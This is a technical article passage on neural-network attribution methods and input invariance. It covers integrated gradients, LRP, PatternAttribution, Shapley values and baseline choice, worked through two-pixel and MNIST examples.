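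### Affine scale invariance

The calculation for integrated gradients is a special case of an older requirement, affine scale invariance, under which attributions must stay the same when the input, baseline and model are all converted to a new zero point and unit. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) illustrates this with temperature, which should get the same attribution in Celsius and in Fahrenheit.

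Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, write the requirement as follows. Let $T$ replace feature $i$ by $c x_i + d$, with $c \neq 0$, and leave the other features alone. Then an attribution method $A$ should satisfy

$$A(F, x, x_0) = A(F \circ T^{-1}, T(x), T(x_0)).$$

The model $F \circ T^{-1}$ converts its input back to the old scale and then runs $F$. If we set $c = 1$ and $d = m_i$ and apply the transformation to each feature in turn, $F \circ T^{-1}$ is the compensated network. Affine scale invariance therefore implies input invariance for constant shifts, provided the baseline is shifted too.

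Integrated gradients gives the same attributions when a feature $x_i$ is converted to $c x_i + d$, provided the baseline is converted the same way and the network is adjusted to keep its predictions unchanged. The converted feature's distance from the baseline becomes $(c x_i + d) - (c x_{0,i} + d) = c(x_i - x_{0,i})$, so $d$ drops out. Its gradient is divided by $c$ at every point on the line between the baseline and the input, so the two factors of $c$ cancel. The other features' distances and gradients don't change.

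Suppose a model contains the term $wT$, with $T$ in °C. With a baseline of 0 °C, a temperature of 20 °C gets a score of $20w$. In Fahrenheit, the temperature is 68, the baseline is 32 and the gradient is $w/1.8$, so the score is still $(68 - 32) \times w/1.8 = 20w$. If someone converts the temperature but leaves the baseline at 0, the baseline becomes 0 °F and the score becomes $37.8w$, the same as with gradient times input.

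Affine scale invariance comes from cost-sharing theory, a branch of economics that studies how to divide the cost of a joint project among its participants. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, credit it to a 1996 manuscript by Sprumont and Wang. They apply it to the more general problem of dividing a change in a known function's value among its variables when they move from one set of values to another. They consider the requirement especially compelling there because many variables have no natural unit or zero point, and some physical quantities, such as a fluid's Reynolds number, lack even a standard reference value.

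Cost-sharing always measures from zero, since zero means that a participant demands nothing. Sun and Sundararajan point out that explaining a change between two other points by subtracting each variable's cost share at the first point from its share at the second breaks affine scale invariance. The subtraction follows a path from the initial values to zero and then to the final values, so the result depends on where zero is. A saliency method with an all-zero baseline has the same defect.

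Affine scale invariance also helps to single out integrated gradients among path methods, which accumulate gradients along some path, straight or not, from the baseline to the input. Sun and Sundararajan prove that a path method satisfies affine scale invariance if it takes one fixed path from (0, …, 0) to (1, …, 1) and stretches it to fit every other baseline and input. Both the straight line and a path that changes one feature at a time in a fixed order meet this condition.

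Lundstrom and Razaviyayn combine affine scale invariance with symmetry preservation, which requires two features to get equal scores if they have equal values and equal baselines and swapping them doesn't change the model. They prove that integrated gradients is the only monotone path method that satisfies both. A path is monotone if no feature ever moves away from its final value. Roughly, affine scale invariance makes every path a stretched copy of the path from all zeros to all ones. On that path, all features start equal and end equal, so symmetry forces them to rise together, which makes the path straight.

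Sundararajan and colleagues had claimed that symmetry was enough to single out the straight-line path. Their proof considered only the path from all zeros to all ones, and critics later found symmetric methods that use a straight line between those two points but not between others. Adding the requirement of affine scale invariance excludes those methods. Lundstrom and colleagues found another gap in the original argument, which used a theorem from cost-sharing to show that only path methods satisfy certain axioms. That theorem assumes a baseline of zero and a cost that never falls when demand rises, and neither condition has to hold for a neural network.

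All these results take the baseline as given. They show that integrated gradients gives the same attributions when the baseline is converted along with the inputs, but they do not establish which baseline to use. The method can therefore satisfy affine scale invariance and still produce different maps for the original and shifted inputs when the baseline is zero for both.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition

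Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, distributes the class score over the pixels by working backwards through the network. As *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) describes it, the procedure has three steps:

1. The output unit starts with a relevance equal to the class score.
2. Each unit passes its relevance down to its inputs, in shares set by a propagation rule.
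3. Each input adds up what it receives and passes it on in turn, until the relevance reaches the pixels.

The pixel scores then add up, at least approximately, to the class score.

Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, gave these rules a derivation. They approximate a function around a root point $\tilde{x}$, where the function is zero, and score each feature by

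$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde{x})\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i).$$

Deep Taylor decomposition uses a root point as its baseline. Ideally, the root point resembles the input but lacks the object that the network detected, such as a photograph with the building blurred out. Finding such a point for a whole network is slow and sometimes impossible, so the method looks for a root separately for each unit, where the function is simple. Different choices of root lead to different propagation rules.

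A compensated shift can change the map only through the last step of this backward pass, where a rule passes relevance from the first hidden layer to the pixels. The relevance arriving at the first hidden layer depends on the class score, the hidden activations and the parameters of later layers, all of which are the same in both networks.

The basic LRP rule gives each input a share proportional to its value times its weight. Kindermans and colleagues describe it as deep Taylor decomposition with a root of zero, and leave the bias out of the denominator:

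$$R_i = \frac{w_i x_i}{w \cdot x}\, R,$$

where $R$ is the relevance of the unit. In the two-pixel network $R$ is the output, 2. Before the shift, $w_i x_i$ is (0, 1) and $w \cdot x$ is 1, so the scores are (0, 2). After it, $w_i x_i$ is (2, 0) and $w \cdot x$ is 2, so the scores are (2, 0). Unlike gradient times input, this rule gives the pixels the full output both times, because the bias gets no share. The shift only changes how the pixels divide it.

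The denominator is also a problem, because $w \cdot x$ changes by $w \cdot m$ under the shift and can come close to zero. For the all-black picture in the original encoding, $w \cdot x$ is exactly zero while the output is 1, and the rule divides 0 by 0. In the shifted encoding, the same picture gets scores of (2, −1). The implementation in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) adds a small positive number to the denominator, which gives the all-black picture scores of (0, 0) before the shift and nearly (2, −1) after it.

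Putting the bias back into the denominator does not help. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016) proves that the rule then equals gradient times input in any network built from ReLUs and max-pooling. Each unit's relevance is its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. The denominator is now the activation, so they cancel, leaving the input times the weights times the gradient. This equals gradient times input by the chain rule. The two-pixel scores are (0, 1) and (2, 0), the same as for gradient times input.

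Another family, the alpha-beta rules, handles positive and negative contributions separately. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) gives the condition $\alpha - \beta = 1$, under which no relevance is lost between layers. With the common setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, only positive contributions count. These contributions are still products of inputs and weights, and the two-pixel scores still go from (0, 2) to (2, 0).

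### The rule for bounded pixels

Pixels, unlike temperatures, have a lowest and a highest possible value, and the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule uses both. With lower bound $l_i$ and upper bound $h_i$, and with $w_i^+$ and $w_i^-$ for the positive and negative parts of a weight, *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) gives a formula that, for a single unit, reads

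$$R_i = \frac{x_i w_i - l_i w_i^+ - h_i w_i^-}{\sum_k \left( x_k w_k - l_k w_k^+ - h_k w_k^- \right)}\, R.$$

The numerator of pixel $i$'s share of the unit's relevance is $w_i(x_i - l_i)$ if the weight is positive and $w_i(x_i - h_i)$ if it is negative, where $l_i$ and $h_i$ are the pixel's lower and upper bounds. Each pixel is therefore compared with the bound that suppresses the unit most, so no pixel gets a negative share. If the bounds shift by the same constant as the input, both differences stay the same, and the attribution map doesn't change.

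In the two-pixel network, the left weight is negative and the right weight is positive, so the rule compares the left pixel with white and the right pixel with black. In the original encoding, the numerators are $-2 \times (0 - 1) = 2$ and $1 \times (1 - 0) = 1$. Dividing the output of 2 in a 2:1 ratio gives scores of (4/3, 2/3). In the shifted encoding, with bounds of −1 and 0, the numerators are $-2 \times (-1 - 0) = 2$ and $1 \times (0 - (-1)) = 1$, so the scores are again (4/3, 2/3).

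The root point for these scores is where the unit switches off on the line from the input to the most suppressive image. It is (2/3, 1/3) in the original encoding and (−1/3, −2/3) in the shifted encoding, which represent the same pair of greys.

If someone re-encodes the images but leaves the bounds at 0 and 1, the numerators become 4 and 0, and the scores are (2, 0). A single pair of bounds taken from the whole data set fails under patterned shifts for the same reason as the black baseline of Kindermans and colleagues. Separate bounds for each pixel solve the problem.

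### PatternAttribution

PatternAttribution is the attribution counterpart of PatternNet. Kindermans and colleagues give its root point as

$$x_0 = x - a\,(w \cdot x), \qquad a \cdot w = 1,$$

where $a$ is the unit's learned pattern. Substituting this root into the deep Taylor rule gives

$$R_i = \frac{w_i (x_i - x_{0,i})}{w \cdot x}\, R = w_i a_i R.$$

The input cancels out, leaving an expression that depends on the weights, the pattern and the relevance. The root point does not move exactly with the data, because $w \cdot x$ changes under the shift, but this factor affects only the distance between the root and the input, and the denominator cancels it.

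For a linear unit with output $y$, the pattern is a normalised covariance:

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, y]}{w \cdot \mathrm{cov}[x, y]}.$$

A shift leaves the covariance unchanged, so the map stays the same even if we re-estimate the patterns on the shifted data. In the two-pixel network, the covariance pattern of (−0.4, 0.2) gives scores of (1.6, 0.4) in both encodings.

PatternAttribution is input invariant if its patterns stay fixed or come from an actual covariance. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that it is invariant by construction, which is too strong for ReLU units. Their estimator for those units, which PatternNet also uses, is not quite a covariance. Re-estimating the pattern with it after the shift changes the scores from (0, 2) to about (2.29, −0.29).

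### DeepLIFT and Shapley values

Like integrated gradients, DeepLIFT compares the input with a baseline, but it takes one large step instead of many small ones. Sundararajan and colleagues describe it as replacing gradients with discrete gradients, where the change in a unit's output between baseline and input is divided by the change in that unit's own input. If the baseline moves with the data, every unit of $f_2$ has the same activation at the shifted baseline as the matching unit of $f_1$ has at the original one, so the differences and the resulting map are the same for both networks. If the baseline stays at zero, DeepLIFT gives the same results as integrated gradients in the two-pixel network, (0, 1) for $f_1$ and (2, 0) for $f_2$.

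DeepLIFT and LRP violate implementation invariance, so their attribution maps can differ between two networks that compute the same function with different layers. This does not affect the comparison between $f_1$ and $f_2$, because their layers match one to one.

SHAP-type methods start from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a jointly produced gain among players. The version that Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley starts at the baseline and switches the features to their input values one at a time. A feature's score is the change in output when it is switched, averaged over all possible orders. Each step evaluates the model on a mixture of input and baseline values. If the input and the baseline both shift by $m$, so does the mixture, and $f_2$ returns the same output for the shifted mixture as $f_1$ does for the original.

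Often no single baseline is obvious, so one draws many from a background sample and averages the results. A background sample taken from the preprocessed data shifts with the inputs. With the four possible images as background, the two-pixel scores are (0.875, 0.375) in both encodings. Using a background sample saved before the re-encoding changes the scores to (2.125, −0.375). This mistake is easy to make when the sample and the network are in different files.

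Another version fixes some features at their input values and averages the output over data points that share those values. A constant shift does not change which data points share values, and Sundararajan and Najmi state that this version always satisfies affine scale invariance. However, it can give non-zero scores to features the model does not use. When they tested it on a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features, the other seven also got non-zero scores. DeepSHAP, a faster approximation, computes Shapley values layer by layer, so its results depend on how the network is built. The compensated network is built the same way as the original, so its DeepSHAP scores also stay the same if the background data are shifted along with the inputs.

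Sundararajan and Najmi note that, for a linear model with independent features, averaging over the data gives the same scores as a single baseline at the feature means $\mu$. Those scores are $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. Gradient times input gives the same scores on mean-subtracted data, so subtracting the mean in preprocessing in effect gives it a sensible baseline.

### Two remedies

To keep preprocessing from changing an attribution, one can either treat the preprocessing as part of the model and attribute the output to the raw inputs, or attribute the output to the preprocessed inputs and apply the same preprocessing to the baseline.

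Suppose one team feeds raw pixels to $f_1$, and another subtracts a constant from the pixels and feeds the result to $f_2$. If the subtraction is counted as part of the second system, both systems compute the same function of the raw pixels. Any method that depends only on that function and the raw input must therefore give both teams the same map, whether or not it uses an explicit baseline. Such methods include the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values. The same argument applies to rescaling, so dividing by the standard deviation no longer changes the gradient map.

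LRP's attributions depend on how the network is divided into layers. If the subtraction remains a separate layer and LRP assigns each value's relevance to the pixel it came from, the zero-root rule still gives (2, 0) for the second team and (0, 2) for the first. Merging the subtraction into the first layer turns the second team's network back into $f_1$, which removes the difference between the two attributions.

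Converting the baseline requires no change to the model, but it works only for methods that have a baseline to convert:

| Method | Attribute to raw inputs | Convert the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | not needed for shifts; also repairs rescaling | does not apply |
| Gradient times input | repairs it | no baseline to convert |
| Integrated gradients | repairs it | repairs it |
| DeepLIFT | repairs it, if the baseline is also a raw input | repairs it |
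| Shapley values | repairs them | repairs them; automatic with a preprocessed background |
| LRP, zero root | repairs it only after merging the layers | no baseline to convert |
| LRP, $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule | repairs it after merging, with raw pixel bounds | repairs it, if the bounds are converted |

Multiplying the gradient by $x - x_0$ instead of $x$ gives gradient times input an explicit baseline, $x_0$. The result does not change under a shift if $x_0$ shifts by the same amount, but this is a different method from gradient times input, and it requires choosing $x_0$.

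Kindermans and colleagues propose normalising the data, which sets a standard zero. If every pipeline subtracts the mean of its own data set, a constant shift disappears before the data reach the network, because the shift changes the mean by the same amount. The shift then no longer affects the attributions from gradient times input and LRP either. The implicit baseline becomes the average input, which differs between data sets. Kindermans and colleagues also caution that normalisation does not guarantee reliable attribution under every transformation.

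Gradient times input on raw inputs still compares every feature with an implicit baseline, the zero of the raw scale. Two teams that start from the same temperature file will get the same scores whatever preprocessing they use, but those scores will depend on whether the file is in Celsius or Kelvin.

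## Whether a changed map is an error

A changed map can be correct. When a method measures contributions relative to a baseline, shifting the input by a constant without shifting the baseline changes the comparison, so the scores can properly differ. The error is reading the two maps as if they were based on the same comparison. Readers can easily make this mistake with gradient times input and the zero-root form of LRP, because the baseline in these methods is implicit.

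### The argument for input invariance

Kindermans and colleagues argue that a saliency map is supposed to explain a prediction, so a method that reacts to something irrelevant to the prediction is unreliable. They worry most about language and audio models, where people cannot easily tell from a map that something has gone wrong.

The argument depends on what it means for a shift to make no difference. $f_1$ and $f_2$ give the same output for the same picture but not for the same input vector, although Kindermans and colleagues describe them as having "an identical f(x)". A compensated shift changes both the function and the vector, and the two changes cancel in the output, but they need not cancel in a score that combines the function and the vector differently.

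So the argument also needs the premise that attribution scores should depend on the picture, not on the numbers that encode it. For most purposes this is hard to deny. Someone who wants to know which strokes made a network classify an image as a 7 does not care whether the file stores black as 0 or as −1. Sundararajan and Najmi likewise say that a feature's zero point and units should not determine its attribution.

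But if the scores belong to the picture rather than to its numerical encoding, so does the baseline. A black baseline has to stay black, so its numbers have to change with the encoding. This reply follows from affine scale invariance, which requires equal attributions only if the user converts the baseline too. On this view, integrated gradients with a zero baseline fails the shift test because the user converted the picture and the network but not the baseline.

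A mismatch between the two maps shows only that the scores depend on the encoding, not which map is wrong. The original network is itself the compensated version of $f_2$ for the shift $-m$, so we have no reason to treat either encoding as the true one.

### Implementation invariance

Implementation invariance applies only to networks that compute the same function. It is easily confused with input invariance because both concern networks that "give the same predictions". Sundararajan and colleagues justify implementation invariance on the grounds that attribution means assigning credit for the output to the input features, however the network is built. They also have a practical worry that a network with more parameters than it needs can represent the same function in several ways, and that training may end at any of them, depending for instance on the starting weights.

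Gradient times input satisfies this requirement, since two networks that compute the same function have the same gradient at the same input. It still fails input invariance, because $f_1$ and $f_2$ are different functions.

Guided backpropagation, by contrast, gives the same map after a compensated shift but can give different maps for two versions of the same function. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ can also be written as $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, using two separate units. At $x = 1$ the gradient is 1 for both versions, but guided backpropagation gives 1 for the first and 2 for the second, because it discards the negative signal that reaches the second unit.

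| Method | Always the same map for two implementations of one function | Always the same map after a compensated shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | yes | yes |
| Gradient times input | yes | no |
| Guided backpropagation | no | yes |
| LRP, zero root | no | no |

Kindermans and colleagues say that gradients, guided backpropagation and PatternNet will all give different results for networks with different weights, even if the networks make identical predictions for every input. The example shows that this can happen with guided backpropagation, but it cannot happen with the gradient, which depends only on the function the network computes.

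The condition "for every input" matters because two models can agree on all the data and still have different gradients. If two features are always equal in the data, adding $x_1 - x_2$ to the model changes no prediction on the data, but it raises the first feature's gradient by 1 and lowers the second's by 1. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) tests a similar case, in which a model has a term that makes no difference on any input the data can contain. The paper counts a score of zero as correct for the variable concerned, but plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and a temporal version of integrated gradients all gave it a nonzero score. The nonzero scores are errors if the user is asking about realistic inputs, but an engineer worried about unusual inputs would want to know about the model's dependence on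 the variable.

### Why contributions need a baseline

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, go further than the reply from affine scale invariance. They argue that attributing a prediction without a baseline is an ill-defined task, and that the complexity of neural networks is not the cause. Their example is a linear model with no constant term, $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$. Relative to a baseline $x_0$, feature $i$ contributes $w_i(x_i - x_{0,i})$, so there is one solution for every baseline. The seemingly obvious answer, $w_i x_i$, is correct only for a baseline of zero.

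Suppose the model is $y = x_1 + 2x_2$ and the input is (20, 5), so the output is 30. With a baseline of zero, the features contribute 20 and 10. If the average input is (18, 1), which gives an output of 20, the contributions relative to the average are 2 and 8. The ranking has reversed, but both answers are right, because the first accounts for the output's difference from 0 and the second for its difference from 20.

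The same reasoning applies to the shift test. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes this kind of attribution as dividing up the difference between a model's values at two points. With an all-zero baseline, that difference for the black-and-white image is 1 in the original encoding and 2 in the shifted one, so no complete method can produce the same map for both.

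This defense works better for integrated gradients than for gradient times input or LRP. A user of integrated gradients chooses the baseline and can convert it. The other two methods have a built-in baseline of zero, and Mamalakis and colleagues point out that users are often unaware of it. Two teams that preprocess their data differently could publish gradient-times-input maps that look comparable but aren't. In that practical sense the charge of unreliability is fair, even though, for a linear model, each map is a correct attribution relative to its own zero baseline.

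The two sides disagree less than the title *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* suggests. Kindermans and colleagues also treat the baseline as a setting the user must choose, and they warn that people can easily misrepresent a model if they don't understand what a baseline implies. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether to blame the method or the user. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline fails if the method is defined to include fixed baseline values, but if the baseline is an input to the method, the error belongs to the user who supplied the wrong one.

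### Sensitivity and contribution

The gradient needs no baseline and passes the shift test, which might look like a counterexample to Mamalakis and colleagues. It passes because it measures something else. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) distinguishes local methods, which describe how the output responds to tiny changes around the input, from global methods, which describe a feature's effect on the output relative to a baseline. (Elsewhere in the field, "local" often means that an explanation concerns a single prediction, which is true of both.)

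One can estimate a gradient by changing a feature by a small amount $h$ and dividing the change in output by $h$. This compares the input with a nearby point. A constant shift moves both points by $m$, so the user does not need to adjust the comparison.

The drawback is that the gradient does not measure how much a feature contributed to the prediction. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) shows this with a regression model in which three of the features have linear effects. The gradient consistently gave each of them a score of about 1, regardless of how much its value had added to the prediction. Gradients also violate a requirement that Sundararajan and colleagues call sensitivity, which says that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. The gradient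 breaks this rule for $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, where the function has levelled off and the gradient is zero.

The case for multiplying the gradient by the input rests on linear models, where, as Sundararajan and colleagues note, practitioners already debug predictions by looking at each coefficient times the feature's value. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) recommends comparing measures of sensitivity separately from estimates of contribution, but the shift test does not keep them separate. When the gradient passes and gradient times input fails, the result does not show that the gradient is better at measuring contributions, because the gradient measures sensitivity.

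The main objection to multiplying by the input, which Kindermans and colleagues credit to *SmoothGrad* (2017), is that zero-valued features always receive zero attribution. This makes sense if zero is the intended baseline, since a feature at its baseline value cannot have contributed to a change from the baseline. But often nobody chose zero deliberately, and a zero-valued feature can matter for a prediction relative to another baseline, as Mamalakis and colleagues point out. With a different baseline, features at that baseline's value receive zero attribution instead, so a user has to pick a baseline for which this does no harm or average over several.

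The gradient can also change when the predictions don't. Classifiers usually turn class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. Adding the same amount to every class score multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, which cancels. This holds even if the amount depends on the input. If someone adds $100x_1$ to every class score, where $x_1$ is the value of the first pixel, the probabilities stay the same for every image, but the gradient of each score with respect to that pixel rises by 100.

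*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) uses this property to show that one can give class-score gradients an arbitrary structure without affecting the classifier. By the standard that Kindermans and colleagues apply to attribution methods, the ordinary gradient map is therefore unreliable too. Taking the gradient of the probability, or of the training loss computed from it, avoids the problem because neither quantity changes. Gradients don't require a baseline, but anyone using them still has to state which output the map explains.

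### Why one map cannot show both

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that, for piecewise-linear functions such as ReLU networks, a single map generally cannot capture both sensitivity and contribution. These functions divide the input space into regions, and within each region the output is $w \cdot x + b$ with fixed weights $w$ and bias $b$.

Their condition for sensitivity is weak dependence. Within a region, the map may depend on $w$ and $b$ but not on $x$, so it is the same at every point. The gradient satisfies this because it equals $w$. Their condition for contribution is a loose form of completeness. The scores and the input must be enough to calculate the output, but the scores do not have to add up to the output.

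The proof counts parameters. A linear function of $D$ input features has $D + 1$ parameters ($D$ weights and a bias), while a map has only $D$ scores. Under weak dependence, two different linear functions must therefore share a map. Their outputs differ somewhere in the region, and there the scores and the input don't determine the output. For example, with one feature, $x + 1$ and $x + 5$ both have a gradient of 1. At $x = 2$ their outputs are 3 and 7, although the input and the score are the same for both.

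The argument requires the scores to vary continuously with the weights and the bias. Otherwise, a single score could encode two numbers by interleaving their digits, though the result would be useless as a heatmap.

Srinivas and Fleuret list two exceptions. In a ReLU network without biases, the gradient and the input are enough to calculate the output. When completeness is measured from a baseline in the same linear region as the input, the bias cancels out of the difference between the two outputs. The first exception applies to the two-pixel network when the shift removes its only bias, so whether the conflict arises can depend on the encoding.

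To illustrate the conflict, they use a function of two features:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} x_1 + 3x_2 & \text{if both are at most 1} \\ 3x_1 + x_2 & \text{if both are greater than 1} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Srinivas and Fleuret apply integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0). At (1.5, 1.5), two thirds of the line from the baseline lies in the first region, where the gradient is (1, 3), and one third lies in the second, where it is (3, 1). The average gradient is (5/3, 7/3), and multiplying it by the change of 1.5 in each feature gives scores of (2.5, 3.5). At (4, 4), only a quarter of the line lies in the first region, and the scores are (10, 6). So $x_2$ appears more important than $x_1$ at (1.5, 1.5) but less important at (4, 4), even though both points lie in the second region, where a small change in $x_1$ has three times the effect of an equal change in $x_2$.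 Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive.

It looks much less strange if the scores are contributions. The function jumps to zero when only one feature exceeds 1, but the following ReLU network has no jumps and gives the same scores:

$$g(x_1, x_2) = \big[x_1 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\big] + \big[3x_2 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)\big].$$

It equals their function wherever both features are at most 1 or both are greater than 1, which covers all of each line. Each bracket contains only one feature. The brackets equal 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5), and 10 and 6 at (4, 4). So integrated gradients gives exactly what each feature adds, and its scores mislead only someone who reads them as sensitivities. Feng and colleagues show that Baseline Shapley gives the same answer as integrated gradients for any additive model like this one, if both use the same baseline.

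### Input invariance is not a stronger weak dependence

For constant shifts, a method can satisfy weak dependence without input invariance, or the reverse, because weak dependence compares different inputs to one network while input invariance compares one picture across two networks. Srinivas and Fleuret are therefore wrong, for these shifts, to describe input invariance as a stronger form of weak dependence. Their suggestion that the failures Kindermans and colleagues found may be unavoidable is also wrong for constant shifts.

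Integrated gradients with a baseline that moves with the data satisfies input invariance, but its scores at (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4) violate weak dependence. An artificial method that multiplies each weight in a region by the region's bias satisfies weak dependence, because its map is the same throughout the region, but violates input invariance. In the two-pixel network, the shift lowers the bias in the active region from 1 to 0, so the map changes from (−2, 1) to (0, 0).

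Srinivas and Fleuret seem to have a stricter requirement in mind, that the map be the same wherever the model has the same linear parameters. This reading is compatible with the general definition from Kindermans and colleagues, that a method should mirror the model's sensitivity. But it conflicts with how Kindermans and colleagues judge integrated gradients with a black baseline, which they count as passing the test for a uniform shift.

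The impossibility result therefore does not set input invariance against completeness. Integrated gradients satisfies both when the user converts the baseline.

### What axioms leave open

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find an experiment that separated the faults of an attribution method from the faults of the model or the side effects of altering the input. Axioms are useful for exposing inconsistencies, such as a method giving different scores for the same picture, model and baseline, but the user still has to choose whether to measure sensitivity or contribution, and which baseline to use.

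Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the output is near zero, so that the scores account for nearly all of the output. This criterion depends on the output, not the pixel values, so a constant shift doesn't affect it. If $f_1(x_0) = 0$, then $f_2(x_0 + m) = 0$.

But several baselines may qualify. In the two-pixel network, the black image does not, because its output is 1, although black is what they usually suggest for object recognition. Two other images give exactly zero: the all-white image, and the image with a white left pixel and a black right pixel. When the input has a black left pixel and a white right pixel, the first baseline gives scores of (2, 0) and the second gives (4/3, 2/3). Mamalakis and colleagues think that a single uninformative baseline should be enough for classification, because the classes already supply the alternatives. Even if so, someone still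 has to choose which uninformative image to use.

Even with a fixed baseline, more than one attribution can be reasonable. Sundararajan and Najmi object that several versions of the Shapley value are justified by the same uniqueness theorem but give very different results. Integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), where the output is 1. Integrated gradients attributes all of it to the first feature, the only one whose increase would raise the output. Baseline Shapley attributes half to each feature, since the output stays at zero unless both rise. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

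## Experiments on pairs of equivalent networks

Kindermans and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, built a second network that compensates for a constant shift in its inputs, and compared the saliency maps of the two. The algebra already determines which maps must change, so the experiment mainly shows how visible the changes are and how far someone can steer them. The study went online on 2 November 2017, and Kindermans and colleagues presented it that year at a workshop of NIPS, a machine-learning conference. Quantus, a toolkit that automates the test, cites the 2019 version, a chapter in the book *Explainable AI*.

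### The digit experiment

The first network takes MNIST images with black stored as 0 and white as 1. It has three fully connected layers of 1,024 ReLU units each. Kindermans and colleagues trained it for 10 epochs, or passes through the training images, to an accuracy of 98.3 per cent. They note that better MNIST classifiers exist but say that the gap does not significantly influence their findings. This is true of whether an attribution method passes or fails, because the derivations hold for any weights, but the weights do affect how a particular heatmap looks.

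The second network takes the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black is −1 and white is 0. Its parameters are those of the first network, without further training, except for the 1,024 first-layer biases. Each bias changes by $-w \cdot m$, which for a shift of −1 is the sum of that unit's 784 weights, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 MNIST image. This construction guarantees that both networks give the same output for every digit, so the second network's accuracy is also 98.3 per cent. Equal accuracy alone would be weak evidence of equivalence, since two classifiers can make the same number of mistakes on different digits.

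Kindermans and colleagues then drew the heatmaps for both networks side by side. They repeated the comparison with two patterned shifts, a checkerboard and a shift designed to plant a drawing of a cat, but showed only attribution methods for those:

| Method | Uniform shift of −1 | Checkerboard | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | same | not shown | not shown |
| Guided backpropagation | same | not shown | not shown |
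| PatternNet | same | not shown | not shown |
| Gradient times input | changed | changed | changed |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | changed | changed | changed |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | same | changed | changed |
| Deep Taylor decomposition, zero root (LRP) | changed | changed | changed |
| PatternAttribution | same | same | same |

The missing entries matter little, because the algebra already rules out a change for these three methods, provided PatternNet keeps its patterns.

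Zero is black in the original encoding, so the two baselines for integrated gradients are the same vector for the first network and differ only for the second.

Kindermans and colleagues also applied SmoothGrad to these methods. Its averaging did not change which maps stayed the same under the uniform shift.

### How large the change is

The study gives no numerical measure of the difference between two heatmaps. For gradient times input one can work it out. If a pixel has value $x_i$ in the original encoding and gradient $g_i$, its score changes from $x_i g_i$ to $(x_i - 1) g_i$:

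| Pixel | Original score | Score after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Black, $x_i = 0$ | 0 | $-g_i$ |
| Mid-grey, $x_i = 0.5$ | $0.5 g_i$ | $-0.5 g_i$ |
| White, $x_i = 1$ | $g_i$ | 0 |

Every grey pixel, such as those along the edge of a pen stroke, has opposite signs in the two maps wherever the gradient is not zero. The maps disagree this strongly even though the two networks give the same output for the digit.

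The uniform shift is also the most realistic of the three, since both encodings are ordinary ways to store a greyscale image. Someone could switch between them without thinking about explanations.

### The checkerboard

Kindermans and colleagues added the checkerboard shift to make the black baseline fail. That baseline uses the same value at every pixel, so it cannot match a shift that varies across pixels.

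Suppose the shift adds nothing to half the squares and a positive constant $c$ to the other half. The baseline stays at 0, so a black pixel in an unchanged square still scores zero. A black pixel in a raised square now has the value $c$, so its score is $c$ times the average gradient along the path from the baseline to the input. Background pixels in every second square therefore receive nonzero scores, and a checkerboard appears in the digit's attribution map.

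Subtracting the mean image would have been a more telling test than adding a checkerboard. Both are patterned shifts, but only the first is ordinary preprocessing for photographs or digits. On MNIST, the mean image is brighter in the middle, where most digits have strokes, than in the corners. Suppose its brightest pixel is 0.5. In a digit where that pixel is black, subtracting the mean image leaves −0.5, the lowest possible value in the data set. The "black" baseline is then −0.5 everywhere. A corner pixel that is black in every image stays at 0, which is now 0.5 above the baseline, so it can get a nonzero score although its score was zero before. The mistake shown with the checkerboard could therefore also happen with routine preprocessing.

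### Planting a cat

For their last demonstration, Kindermans and colleagues drew a cat by hand and chose the shift that would make it appear in the map of one digit. They used the formula for producing a chosen gradient-times-input map, dividing the chosen map by the gradient, pixel by pixel, and subtracting the input.

For example, in the two-pixel network, the image with a black left pixel and a white right pixel has input (0, 1), gradient (−2, 1), and original map (0, 1). Suppose someone wants the map (5, 0), which gives all the credit to the left pixel.

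1. The left pixel needs a shift of $5/(-2) - 0 = -2.5$, and the right pixel needs $0/1 - 1 = -1$. So $m = (-2.5, -1)$.
2. The shifted input is (−2.5, 0).
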